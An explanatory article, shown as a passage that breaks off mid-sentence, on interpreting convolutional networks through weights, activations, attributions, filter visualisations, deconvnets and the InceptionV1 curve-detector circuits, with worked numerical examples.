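# Tracing intermediate computations and visualising convolutional filters to interpret neural networks

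## Intermediate results, weights and convolutional filters

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the brightness values of a photograph, into an output, such as a score for each of a thousand labels, through a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations arranged in layers. Each layer takes the numbers that the previous layer produced, multiplies them by constants, adds up the products and passes the sums on, usually after clipping them. A single run from input to output is called a forward pass, and any value that the network computes during it is an intermediate result. Anyone with a copy of the network can run it and print every number.

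People nevertheless call neural networks black boxes, because reading several million numbers does not by itself show how a network works. They want traceability, the ability to follow a model's intermediate results and say what each contributes to the output. Much of the early work on traceability concerned convolutional networks, which process an image by sliding small grids of numbers across it. Drawing these grids as pictures seemed a good place to start because they are small.

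### Weights, activations and attributions

Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the forward pass as a graph without loops, in which the nodes are operations and the edges carry the result of one operation to the next. The operations use two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. A weight sets how strongly one unit of the network affects another. After training, it is the same for every input, so a picture of weights describes the network in general. An activation is the value a unit takes for one input, so a picture of activations describes the network's response to that input. In a convolutional layer, the activations form parallel grids, called channels or feature maps. In a University of Washington lecture, Farhadi and Pratt (2026) show one such layer as 128 grey images of 13 × 13 pixels for a single input.

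Attributions are a different sort of thing, since the network never computes them in the course of its work. An attribution is an estimate, which somebody makes afterwards, of how much a part contributed to an output. The most common recipe, according to Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, takes a derivative. Write X for the input, X₀ for the photograph in question and o for the score of one label. The attribution map is then

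S = ∂o/∂X, evaluated at X = X₀

and it gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter.

Weight, activation and attribution can differ widely even for a single connection. If a unit feeds the output through a weight of 3 but has an activation of 0 for a given photograph, it adds nothing to that output. One attribution method takes the derivative of the output with respect to the unit, which is 3. Another multiplies that derivative by the activation, which gives 0. Both values are correct, since the first measures how strongly the output responds to a small increase in the unit's activation and the second measures what the unit added for this photograph.

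Disagreements between attribution methods are harder to dismiss on real networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that different methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction, and that some are insensitive to the network's parameters. Lipton (2016) warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that a derivative map is only a local explanation, because moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

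### The demand that every part make sense

Lipton's paper is better known for distinguishing several unrelated properties that researchers were calling "interpretable". One is simulatability, which means that a person could take the input and parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. Large networks have too many calculations for this. Another is decomposability, which means that "each input, parameter, and calculation" has an intuitive explanation, even if a person couldn't work through them all. A decision tree does well if each node is a plain test, such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure exceeds 150. Pixels meet the requirement for inputs, but a model that uses anonymous or heavily engineered variables is not decomposable, however simple its calculations are.

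Later work still uses this vocabulary. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) used it in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a survey of about 400 contributions, and Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* to classify the models in their benchmark. They class linear and additive models as decomposable. The only neural network in the benchmark has an additive design, and ordinary deep networks appear only for contrast.

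Lipton was wary of decomposability even in linear models, where it looks easiest. The weight connecting an input to the output depends on which other inputs the model includes, so it can't simply be read as the strength of their association. For example, the weight connecting vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency. In a network's hidden layers (those between input and output), the other inputs are also products of training, and nobody has named them.

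*Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues, 2020) offers some evidence on how well people follow chained calculations. It reports a survey in which 334 people answered multiple-choice questions about short formulas. One question asked for the approximate value of (5x₁ + 1)/cos(x₂ − 3.14) at x₁ = 8 and x₂ = 6.28, which is −41. The researchers combined correctness and confidence into a percentage score and fitted a linear model to it. Each additional symbol in a formula lowered the score by 0.2 points. Each operation beyond ordinary arithmetic, such as a sine or a root, lowered it by 3.4 points, and each case of one such operation applied directly to the result of another lowered it by a further 4.5. The model was fitted to 73 data points and explains about half of the variation, and the formulas were tiny, so extrapolating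 to a fifty-layer network would be rash. Still, the trend is discouraging for anyone tracing a deep network, because nearly every layer applies another non-arithmetic operation to the results of earlier ones.

Applied to a trained image classifier, decomposability is a rather bold empirical claim. The claim is that many hidden parts of an ordinary classifier are intelligible even though nobody designed them to be. This means that a person can take one unit, state what it detects, see in its weights how it combines units from the previous layer, and repeat this until the path from pixels to label makes sense.

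### One filter by hand

At the smallest scale the claim is simply true. A convolutional layer computes, for output channel j at position (x, y), the sum

z(x, y, j) = b(j) + Σ W(u, v, i, j) · a(x + u, y + v, i)

Here a(x, y, i) is the activation of input channel i at position (x, y), W holds the weights, and b(j) is a constant, with both W and b(j) learned in training. The sum runs over every input channel i and over the positions (u, v) of a small window, often 3 × 3. The layer uses the same weights at every position in the image. The operation is usually called convolution, although, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Convolutions for Images* notes, its mathematical name is cross-correlation.

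Take a grey image, so that there is one input channel, set b to 0, and let the window hold these nine weights:

| | left | middle | right |
|---|---|---|---|
| top | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| centre | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| bottom | −1 | 0 | 1 |

On a uniform patch where every pixel has brightness 5, each row gives −5 + 0 + 5 = 0, so the total is 0. On a patch that goes from dark to bright, with rows of 2, 2, 8, each row gives −2 + 0 + 8 = 6, and the three rows add up to 18. The mirror image, with rows of 8, 2, 2, gives −18. The filter subtracts the left column from the right one, so a large positive or negative result means that brightness changes from left to right across the patch.

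Most convolutional networks then apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The 18 stays 18, but the −18 becomes 0, so the bright-to-dark patch now has the same value in this channel as the uniform one.

Suppose the layer also contains the mirror-image filter, with all signs reversed, and a unit in the second layer adds the two channels at the same position, each with a weight of 1.

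| Each row of the patch | Filter, after ReLU | Mirror filter, after ReLU | Second-layer unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| 8, 2, 2 | 0 | 18 | 18 |

The second-layer unit responds to a vertical edge of either direction but not to a uniform patch. Its computation is fully traceable because, for any patch, a person can follow an output such as 18 back to the filter that produced it, and from there to the pixels.

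The ReLU is essential to the result. Without it, the two channels would hold 18 and −18, or −18 and 18, and the second-layer unit would compute 0 for every patch. Anyone who multiplied the two layers' weights together and left out the ReLU would conclude that the unit does nothing. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues give non-linear steps like this one as a reason why pictures of hidden-layer weights may mislead.

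### What the 18 stands for, and whether it matters

Even in this example, the value alone does not identify the pattern in the patch. A smooth ramp with rows of 2, 5, 8 also gives 18. So does a black patch with a single pixel of brightness 18 in its right column, which few people would call a vertical edge. Although the arithmetic is fully known, calling the filter a "vertical edge detector" is a claim about which patterns produce high values in the images the network actually receives, and supporting it would require looking at many of those images.

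*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) compares interpreting a trained network to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. The weights are the machine instructions, and the units are roughly like registers, whose contents a programmer can read at any moment, but without the variable names that would explain them. The paper notes that researchers can observe every activation, weight and gradient, a level of access that neuroscientists would greatly value when studying a brain, but that the challenge "lies in determining what those values represent". Looking for one meaning per channel may also be a mistake. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* cautions that no single channel need be an edge detector, since edges may correspond to some combination of channels.

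Even if the label is correct, the network may not use the unit's value. If every outgoing weight from the second-layer unit were zero, the unit would still detect vertical edges, but the output would not depend on it. Trained networks are seldom this clear-cut, but a representation that looks important can still have no effect on the output. *Representation Without Control* (2026) calls a variable "epiphenomenal" if it can be read from the activations but has no causal connection to the output.

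Researchers often run into this problem with probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict some property of the input from one layer's activations. If a probe predicts well, the activations contain information about the property, or at least about something correlated with it. Barez and colleagues describe how inferences from a probe's success can go wrong. A flexible probe may compute the property itself rather than read it from the activations. Researchers gauge this risk by training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtracting its accuracy from that of the original. This comparison helps show what the activations contain, but not whether later layers use that information, which may be left over from earlier processing.

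### From one filter to a whole layer

The hand-made filter had one input channel. In general, the weights between two convolutional layers form an array with four dimensions, which Voss and colleagues give as relative x position, relative y position, input channels and output channels. A filter is all the weights that produce one output channel. The part of a filter that applies to one input channel is a kernel slice, a flat grid like the one above that can be drawn as a small image.

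The first layer of a colour network has red, green and blue input channels, so the three slices of a filter can be combined into one colour image. This is why first-layer filters, especially AlexNet's, became the standard illustration of what a network learns. Channels in deeper layers do not correspond to colours, so their slices cannot be combined this way. A hidden layer with 256 input channels and 128 output channels has 256 × 128 = 32,768 kernel slices, or 294,912 weights if each slice is 3 × 3. Looking at each slice for five seconds would take about 45 hours for this one layer, and would reveal little. A vertical-edge slice is easy to understand when it acts on pixels. If the same nine weights act on channel 57 of the previous layer, the output rises when that channel is strong on the right and weak on the left, but this explains little unless we know what channel 57 responds to.

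Feature visualisation labels such units with a picture. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a method that starts from an image of random noise and a chosen target, which may be one unit at one position or a whole channel. The method computes the derivative of the target's activation with respect to every pixel, changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats, while the network's weights stay fixed. Attribution uses the same kind of derivative but computes it once, on a real photograph, whereas feature visualisation recomputes it after each change to the image. For the hand-made filter (taken before the ReLU), the left column would grow dark and the right column bright, while the middle column, whose weights are zero, would keep its initial noise. On a deep network, the basic method often produces a dense high-frequency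 pattern that activates the unit strongly but doesn't look like anything recognisable. The paper describes several ways to counter this, including penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, shifting, rotating or scaling the image slightly before each step, and using a second model that has learned what natural images look like. These measures do not by themselves establish that the finished picture is reliable.

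To test by intervention whether a network uses an internal value or a weight, researchers change it, run the rest of the forward pass, and compare the output with the original. Changing an activation affects only that run, while changing a weight affects every later input. Setting a value to zero is called ablation, though many researchers also use the word for other replacements. In the example above, ablating the first filter's channel would lower the second-layer unit from 18 to 0 on the dark-to-bright patch and leave it at 18 on the bright-to-dark one. Because a unit may rarely be zero in normal operation, some researchers substitute its average over a dataset. Others insert the unit's activation from a different input, a technique called activation patching, which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe in detail in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Cirillo and colleagues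 demonstrate patching on a network that classifies sounds from images of their frequencies. They ran the network on a recording of rain, but replaced the output of one module in its first block with that module's output for a vacuum cleaner. The score for "vacuum cleaner" rose from 0.002 to 7.753, and the network changed its answer from rain to vacuum cleaner. The same swap in the second or third block also changed the answer, but swaps in later blocks did not.

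## AlexNet's first-layer filters and the faults they revealed

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. Its error rate was 16.4%, compared with about 26% for the runner-up. Their paper included a picture of all 96 filters in the network's first layer. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2014) wrote in *Visualizing and Comparing Convolutional Neural Networks* that the picture's purpose was to judge whether the trained weights differed from random ones.

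Each filter in AlexNet's first layer has 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights. To draw a filter's red, green and blue slices as one colour image, a program shifts and rescales the weights so that none is negative. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that an 11 × 11 grid is large enough to show a recognisable pattern. Many of the 96 images contain light and dark stripes at some angle, strongest near the middle and fading outwards. Engineers call this pattern a Gabor filter, and it responds to edges and stripes at that angle. Other images show soft blobs of colour.

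### Why the picture is also the best patch

Before the ReLU, a first-layer unit computes nothing but a weighted sum of pixels. Write w for the list of 363 weights and x for the 363 pixel values of a patch, measured as differences from an average image. Leaving out the constant b, the result is

z = w · x = |w| |x| cos θ

where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists, taken as vectors, and θ is the angle between them. The length |x| measures the contrast of the patch. If the contrast is fixed, only θ can vary, and z is largest when x is a positive multiple of w. The patch then looks like the filter, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto note.

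This helps explain why the hand-made edge filter gave 18 both for a smooth ramp with rows of 2, 5, 8 and for a black patch with a single pixel of brightness 18. With its average subtracted, the ramp has rows of −3, 0, 3, which is three times the filter, and its contrast is √54, or about 7.3. The single-pixel patch reaches 18 only because its contrast is more than twice as high, at about 17. The picture of a filter therefore shows the most effective pattern, but it doesn't show which pattern produced a particular response of 18.

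Rescaling each filter separately to the full range of brightness also makes a filter with tiny weights look as vivid as one with huge weights.

### What Zeiler and Fergus saw

The best-known practical use of these pictures came a year later, when Zeiler and Fergus examined the first two layers of AlexNet and of their own variants and found several faults (*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, 2013).

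"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" reports that a few first-layer filters dominated the rest while its own network was being trained. To prevent this, any filter whose weights had a root mean square above 0.1 was scaled back to that value. In AlexNet itself, the first-layer filters were a mixture of very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. Some were "dead", with no distinct pattern. The second layer showed aliasing, where fine detail had turned into false coarse patterns.

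Zeiler and Fergus attributed the aliasing to the first layer's stride, the number of pixels the window moves between one calculation and the next. AlexNet's stride was 4. Suppose a photograph contains stripes that repeat every 5 pixels. A filter applied at pixels 0, 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 samples the stripes at 0, 4/5, 3/5, 2/5 and 1/5 of their cycle, and then at 0 again. The resulting feature map contains a wave, absent from the photograph, that repeats every 20 pixels. With a stride of 2, the samples are close enough together to capture the stripes. Sampling misrepresents patterns that repeat in less than twice the stride, so reducing the stride from 4 to 2 lowers the limit from 8 pixels to 4.

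They reduced the first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 and the stride from 4 to 2. The new filters were more distinctive, fewer of them were dead, and the aliasing disappeared from the second layer. Error on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images also fell. In the table, top-1 error is the share of images where the network's highest-scoring label is wrong, and top-5 error is the share where the right label is not among the five highest-scoring.

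| Single network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet as published | 40.7% | 18.2% |
| Zeiler and Fergus's copy of AlexNet | 40.5% | 18.1% |
| Redesigned network | 38.4% | 16.5% |
| Redesigned, with more channels in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5% | 16.0% |

Top-5 error fell by 1.6 percentage points between the second and third rows, which are the fair comparison because the same people trained both networks. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) cites the episode as an example of how understanding a network can suggest improvements.

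I would not lean on those 1.6 points too hard as proof of the diagnosis, though.

The redesign also changed the stride in the second layer and added connections in layers 3 to 5 that AlexNet lacked because its makers had split it across two graphics processors. Zeiler and Fergus did not report results for a network with only one of these changes. Adding channels to the middle layers, which they did not justify with visualisations, improved the result by another half a point.

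An unfamiliar-looking first layer is a reason to investigate a network, but not a fault in itself. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) describes an ImageNet classifier whose first layer had 11 × 11 filters and a stride of 4, the settings that Zeiler and Fergus had abandoned. The usual Gabor filters appeared only in its third layer, yet its top-1 error of 41.2% was close to AlexNet's, with about a sixth as many weights.

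### Why the second layer needs another method

Drawing the second layer's weights as colour images could not have revealed the aliasing, because that layer's input channels are not colours. Fleuret's *Looking at parameters* shows the difference between first-layer and second-layer filters in LeNet, a small network trained on handwritten digits. The 32 first-layer filters look like edges at various angles. Each second-layer filter appears as 32 separate grey squares, which Fleuret calls harder to interpret because there are more channels and the inputs have already passed through a non-linear step.

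The non-linear step would be an obstacle even with very few channels. The second-layer unit described earlier, which adds the outputs of the hand-made edge filter and its mirror image, gives 18 both for a patch with rows of 2, 2, 8 and for one with rows of 8, 2, 2. The average of the two patches has rows of 5, 2, 5, and the unit gives 0 for it. If the unit computed a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, it would also give 18 for the average. So no single picture of pixel weights can describe this unit, and the argument that a filter looks like its best patch no longer applies.

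Researchers later made some deeper weights readable by labelling InceptionV1's channels with pictures and by displaying ConvNeXt's depthwise filters, which do not mix channels. Zeiler and Fergus instead worked backwards from activations.

### Tracing an activation back to pixels

Their method is the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the operations of a trained network in reverse. One of these operations is max pooling, which shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window. If a window holds 1, 7, 0 and 3, max pooling passes on the 7 and discards the rest. The output doesn't include the 7's position in the window, so the deconvnet needs a record of it.

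1. Run a photograph through the network and record the position of the maximum in every pooling window. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Choose one activation in a higher layer and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at its recorded position and filling the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Apply a ReLU.
5. Multiply each remaining value by the weights of the filter that produced its channel, and add the products at the positions that the filter originally read.
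6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out the unpooling where a layer has none, until the result is an array of pixels.

Zeiler and Fergus made such pictures for each channel's nine strongest activations over the validation images and set them beside the original patches. Second-layer channels responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, third-layer ones to textures such as mesh, and fourth-layer ones to more specific things such as dogs' faces. The nine patches for one fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common, but the reconstructions highlighted the grass in the background.

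They also checked the pictures by intervening on the input rather than inside the network. They slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the activity of the strongest fifth-layer channel and the classifier's score for the correct label. The channel's activity dropped when the square covered the part that appeared in the reconstruction, which is good evidence that this part had activated the channel. They showed this for three photographs. In one, the strongest channel responded to text on a car, but the classifier's score depended most on the wheel. An accurate trace of a strong activation may therefore still miss what most affected the answer.

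### What the trace leaves out

A deconvnet picture describes one activation for one photograph. Springenberg and colleagues stress that, because it uses switches from that photograph, it does not directly show what the unit has learned. It also does not show the weights of the connections along the way, or the inputs that would have lowered the activation. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (2015) notes that the backward ReLU discards negative evidence, and that image-specific information enters the backward pass only through the starting output and the pooling positions.

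With the hand-made filters, tracing a first-layer activation of 18 back to pixels gives a picture of 18 times the filter, whether the patch was a ramp, a sharp edge or a single bright pixel. When the second-layer unit is traced back for the patch with rows of 8, 2, 2, the deconvnet sends 18 to both first-layer channels, although only the mirror filter was active. This happens because its ReLU passes any positive value travelling backwards, whether or not the channel was active on the forward pass. The two filters are exact opposites, so their contributions cancel and the picture is blank.

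An ordinary derivative avoids this error, since it passes nothing back through a channel that the forward ReLU had set to zero. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, showed that the treatment of the ReLU is the only difference between the derivative and the deconvnet. Springenberg and colleagues found that the deconvnet did not give sharp pictures for the higher layers of their network, which had no pooling. They combined the two methods into guided backpropagation, which gave much cleaner pictures by dropping a value if either the ReLU's forward input or the value being passed back is negative.

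Clean pictures turned out to be poor evidence of what a network had learned. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, applied both methods to VGG-16, a 16-layer image classifier, with random weights. Both reproduced fine details of a photograph of a cat, although the network was untrained. Roughly, this happens because averaging many random filters that all respond positively to a patch cancels most of their differences and leaves something that resembles the patch. Pooling has a similar selective effect in the deconvnet, because the maximum in a window usually comes from a position where the filter responded positively.

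In the trained VGG-16, pictures traced from different labels were almost identical. Nie and colleagues also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The deconvnet picture hardly changed, but the map of ordinary derivatives changed a great deal. These tests don't refute the earlier observations about corners and dogs' faces, because they started from the scores for whole labels, while Zeiler and Fergus mostly traced single channels in convolutional layers. But they mean that a recognisable reconstruction may get its detail from the photograph rather than from anything the network learned.

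### Atom types in place of colours

Displaying first-layer weights directly has no such problem. The meaning of the input channels must be known, but they need not be colours. In *Visualizing Convolutional Neural Network Protein-Ligand Scoring*, Hochuli, Helbling and colleagues (2018) used this method on a network that estimates how well a small molecule, called a ligand, binds to a protein. The input is a three-dimensional grid with 35 channels, each holding the density of one type of atom, such as zinc in the protein or chlorine in the ligand. The first layer has 32 filters, each with 3 × 3 × 3 weights for every atom type, or 945 weights per filter.

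Thirty-five channels can't be shown as one colour, so Hochuli and colleagues charted the average weight for each filter and atom type. Metals and other rare atoms had low average weights in every filter, which suggested merging them into one generic type to make the network faster. Nine filters had mostly negative weights on common protein atoms and a negative bias. Because densities are never negative, such filters tend to produce negative sums, which the ReLU turns into zeros. Hochuli and colleagues suspected that training had in effect switched these filters off and that a smaller network might do as well, but they acknowledged that the filters might instead detect some subtle spatial arrangement. Recording the filters' activations over many molecules would help show which explanation is right.

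The chart could not show why the network gave a particular ligand a low score. To find out, Hochuli and colleagues used three attribution methods, but the methods' scores for individual atoms mostly did not correlate with one another.

### First-layer filters today

Engineers still look at first-layer filters as a quick check on training, since noisy patterns can mean that it stopped too early. Edge patterns reveal little about a network's task. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), first layers often converge to edge and blob detectors whatever the network is for. In *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs*, Ricci, Bardone and Goldt (2025) obtained filters much like AlexNet's from ImageNet patches without using any labels. They used independent component analysis, which looks for weighted sums of pixels whose values are distributed as differently as possible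 from a bell curve. In three convolutional networks, this departure from a bell curve increased sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps, and AlexNet's Gabor filters formed during that period. This suggests that the filters reflect the statistics of photographs more than ImageNet's 1,000 labels.

Edges do not always appear in first-layer filters, either. *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) compares first-layer filters from four learning rules on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour images. The filters were patches of opposing colours. On a measure of how Gabor-like they were, standard training scored 1.99 and random weights scored 1.73, a small gap given the spread within each group.

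The main remaining research use of examining first-layer filters is probably to compare training methods. In *The Shape of Events*, Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026) trained image classifiers to imitate a network that had learned from event cameras, which record only changes in brightness. In a classifier trained purely by imitation, the first-layer filters were visibly smoother than usual, and neighbouring weights and colour channels were more strongly correlated. A second classifier, which also learned from ordinary labels, stayed close to the normal network on both correlations. However, it behaved differently when the test photographs were converted to grey, losing 5.1 percentage points of accuracy while the normal network lost 11.5.

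## Reading hidden-layer weights: curve and boundary detectors in InceptionV1

Kernel slices in a hidden layer are hard to interpret without knowing what the input channels respond to. A group at OpenAI that included Chris Olah and Nick Cammarata set out to work this out for InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers built in 2014 to classify ImageNet photographs. The group published its results in 2020 and 2021 as a series of articles in the online journal Distill. The articles call each channel a neuron. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, put the total at about 10,000 neurons, of which the group understood about 3,000 quite well. The share it understood was highest in the first five layers, at about 80%.

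### Labelling both ends of a connection

*Visualizing Weights* describes the basic procedure:

1. Choose an output neuron.
2. Find the input channels with the largest weights to that neuron, positive or negative.
3. Make a feature visualisation of the output neuron and of each of these inputs, and use the pictures as labels.
4. Draw the kernel slice for each input as a small grid, with different colours for positive and negative weights.

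The pictures label the neurons, as variable names label values in a program. A reader can see, for instance, that in the lower half of the grid, a neuron labelled with a picture of a car has positive weights from a neuron labelled with a picture of a wheel.

A variant of the procedure makes one picture for each position in the filter, showing the input neurons combined according to their weights at that position. For one car neuron, the pictures show windows at the upper positions and wheels at the lower ones. The pictures are quick to understand, but they fail where a single position responds to several very different things.

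The grids on display are often not stored anywhere in the network. Many InceptionV1 neurons sit behind a bottleneck, where a 1×1 convolution first squeezes the input channels into a much smaller number and a 3×3 or 5×5 convolution then operates on those. If U(i, k) is the weight from input channel i to bottleneck channel k, and V(u, v, k, j) is the weight from there to output channel j at window position (u, v), then the displayed weight is

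W(u, v, i, j) = Σ U(i, k) · V(u, v, k, j), summed over k

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, acknowledge that this product leaves out the ReLU between the two convolutions.

### A curve made of smaller curves

The group's best-known example is a family of ten neurons in mixed3b, the fifth layer. They respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of around 60 pixels, each most strongly at a different orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in the previous layer, mixed3a.

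When an early curve detector and a later one have the same orientation, the 5×5 grid of weights connecting them has strong positive values in the shape of the curve and zero or slightly negative values around it. An invented grid for an arch illustrates this.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Row 3 | 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
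| Row 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the early detector has an activation of 1 at the seven positions with a weight of 2, and 0 elsewhere. The slice then adds 14 to the later neuron's sum. If the same arch of activations is two rows lower, the slice adds −3. So the later neuron responds when many short pieces of curve, each at a suitable angle, line up along one longer curve.

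The other slices fit the same account. Early detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve. When an early detector's orientation differs slightly from the mixed3b neuron's, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the curve where the two match better. The whole pattern also rotates with the preferred orientation from one mixed3b neuron to the next. This rotation is probably the most persuasive of the three observations, because one could easily see a curve in a single 5×5 grid by chance, but would be much less likely to see it turn by the right amount across a family of neurons.

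### Seven arguments that the neurons detect curves

Olah and colleagues knew that many researchers doubted such labels, and they offered seven arguments for this one.

| Argument | What the group observed | Rests on reading weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Feature visualisation | Images optimised to activate the neurons reliably contain curves | No |
| 2. Dataset examples | Photographs with strong responses contain curves at the expected orientation | No |
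| 3. Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate the neurons near the expected orientation; straight lines and sharp corners do not activate them strongly | No |
| 4. Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron's response fades and the next one's grows | No |
| 5. Implementation | The incoming weights form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves | Yes |
| 6. Use | Neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces take input from the curve detectors in the expected way | Yes |
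| 7. Hand-written circuit | Neurons with weights set by hand behave much like the trained ones | Yes |

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) gives the details behind the first four, mostly for one neuron, mixed3b:379. Without seeing the neuron's activations, Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves facing another way. Almost all strong activations came from curves, but strong activations are rare. The neuron is active in only 11% of cases, usually very weakly, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the patches with such weak activations. Curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the neuron's total activation across the dataset.

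*Curve Detectors* attributes the remainder to labelling errors and noisy images. To check, the group multiplied each mixed3a activation by its weight to the neuron and made a feature visualisation of the result. Many of these pictures contained faint curves that Cammarata had missed. The check is weaker than it looks, because the neuron's main inputs are line and curve detectors, so a picture built from them will tend to look curved.

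Drawn curves avoid the labelling problem because the experimenter knows their exact radius and orientation. Some drawn curves raised the neuron's activation 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. Among angles, the neuron responded most strongly to those that most resembled a curve in its preferred orientation. The neurons therefore detect curves, but not very robustly, since barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations.

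The family also has two large gaps, orientations to which none of the ten neurons responds much. The group thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two quite different orientations, partly filled them. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) looked for better detectors for these orientations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as a sum of a few patterns from a long list. Each pattern may involve many neurons. Some patterns matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to curves in the gaps. The double-curve neuron mixed3b:359 split mainly into two single-curve patterns and one double-curve pattern. The double-curve pattern weakened when Gorton trained the autoencoder to use fewer patterns at a time, which suggests that it was partly an artefact. Gorton presents these results as examples,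 not a systematic survey, but they show a limit of weight diagrams with one label per neuron, which don't show a detector spread over several neurons as a single unit.

The arguments from weights are also less independent of the pictures than they appear in the table. Reading a curve-detecting procedure from the weights relies on labels for the mixed3a neurons, and those labels come largely from feature visualisations and dataset examples. If the early "curve detectors" responded to something else, the same grid would need a different interpretation. The weights do add a constraint, because the labels in both layers have to fit the connections between the layers. For curves they do fit, apart from many small weights that Olah and colleagues could not explain.

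### A replica with hand-set weights

For the seventh argument, the group built its own curve detector by choosing a network's weights instead of training it, as described in *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021). According to Olah, the network had hundreds of neurons in five layers, and a small Python program filled in the weights. Its roughly 50,000 parameters follow a short recipe. Edge filters feed line detectors, lines and small curves feed larger curves, and each step uses rotated copies of the same pattern. When the group drew curves with a range of radii and orientations, the hand-made neurons responded approximately as the trained ones did.

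The replica is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram, because a person can look at a grid of weights and propose an explanation that would never work, whereas the replica had to compute actual responses. Its success shows that the recipe is sufficient to produce responses of roughly this kind.

The replica does not show that the trained network uses only this recipe. Suppose one unit computes ReLU(a) and another computes ReLU(a + 5b). They agree on every image for which b is 0. If a measures curvature and b measures fur, clean drawings of curves cannot distinguish the units because they contain no fur, but photographs of dogs can. The actual replica handles colour and texture less well than the trained neurons do.

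A more thorough comparison of outputs might, in principle, settle the matter. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) proved that one can often recover the architecture, weights and biases of an unknown ReLU network by observing only its output. But their method relies on querying the network at inputs chosen for that purpose. Approximate agreement on drawings that vary in radius and orientation is a far less demanding test.

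Editing the trained network is more direct. Olah and colleagues point out that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. Olah gives an example from another InceptionV1 circuit, which detects animal heads facing left and right through two mirrored pathways. When the group removed a neuron for right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right.

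### Expanded weights and the boundary detectors

Multiplying weights across a bottleneck is one case of a more general method. To see how a neuron depends on neurons several layers back, researchers multiply the weights of all the layers in between. *Visualizing Weights* calls the results expanded weights. In practice, researchers compute them by replacing each non-linear step with the nearest linear one, or ignoring it, and then taking a derivative through the network.

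Expanded weights can reveal a simple pattern that no single layer shows. The neuron mixed3b:208 responds to patches with a black-and-white centre. Its five strongest inputs are somewhat repetitive, since they all distinguish black and white from colour. Multiplying the weights back one more layer, to conv2d2, shows that together these inputs respond to an absence of colour in the middle of the patch.

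The method can also erase a strong effect. Consider a unit that computes

y = ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a)

| a | b | ReLU(a − b) | ReLU(b − a) | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output y is |a − b|, the absolute difference between the inputs. We get the expanded weight from a to y by multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products. The path through the first hidden unit gives 1 × 1 = 1 and the path through the second gives −1 × 1 = −1, so the total is 0. The expanded weight from b is also 0. From these weights alone, we would wrongly conclude that y doesn't depend on either input.

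A better linear substitute for the ReLU would not help. Any ReLU can be split into a linear part and an even part:

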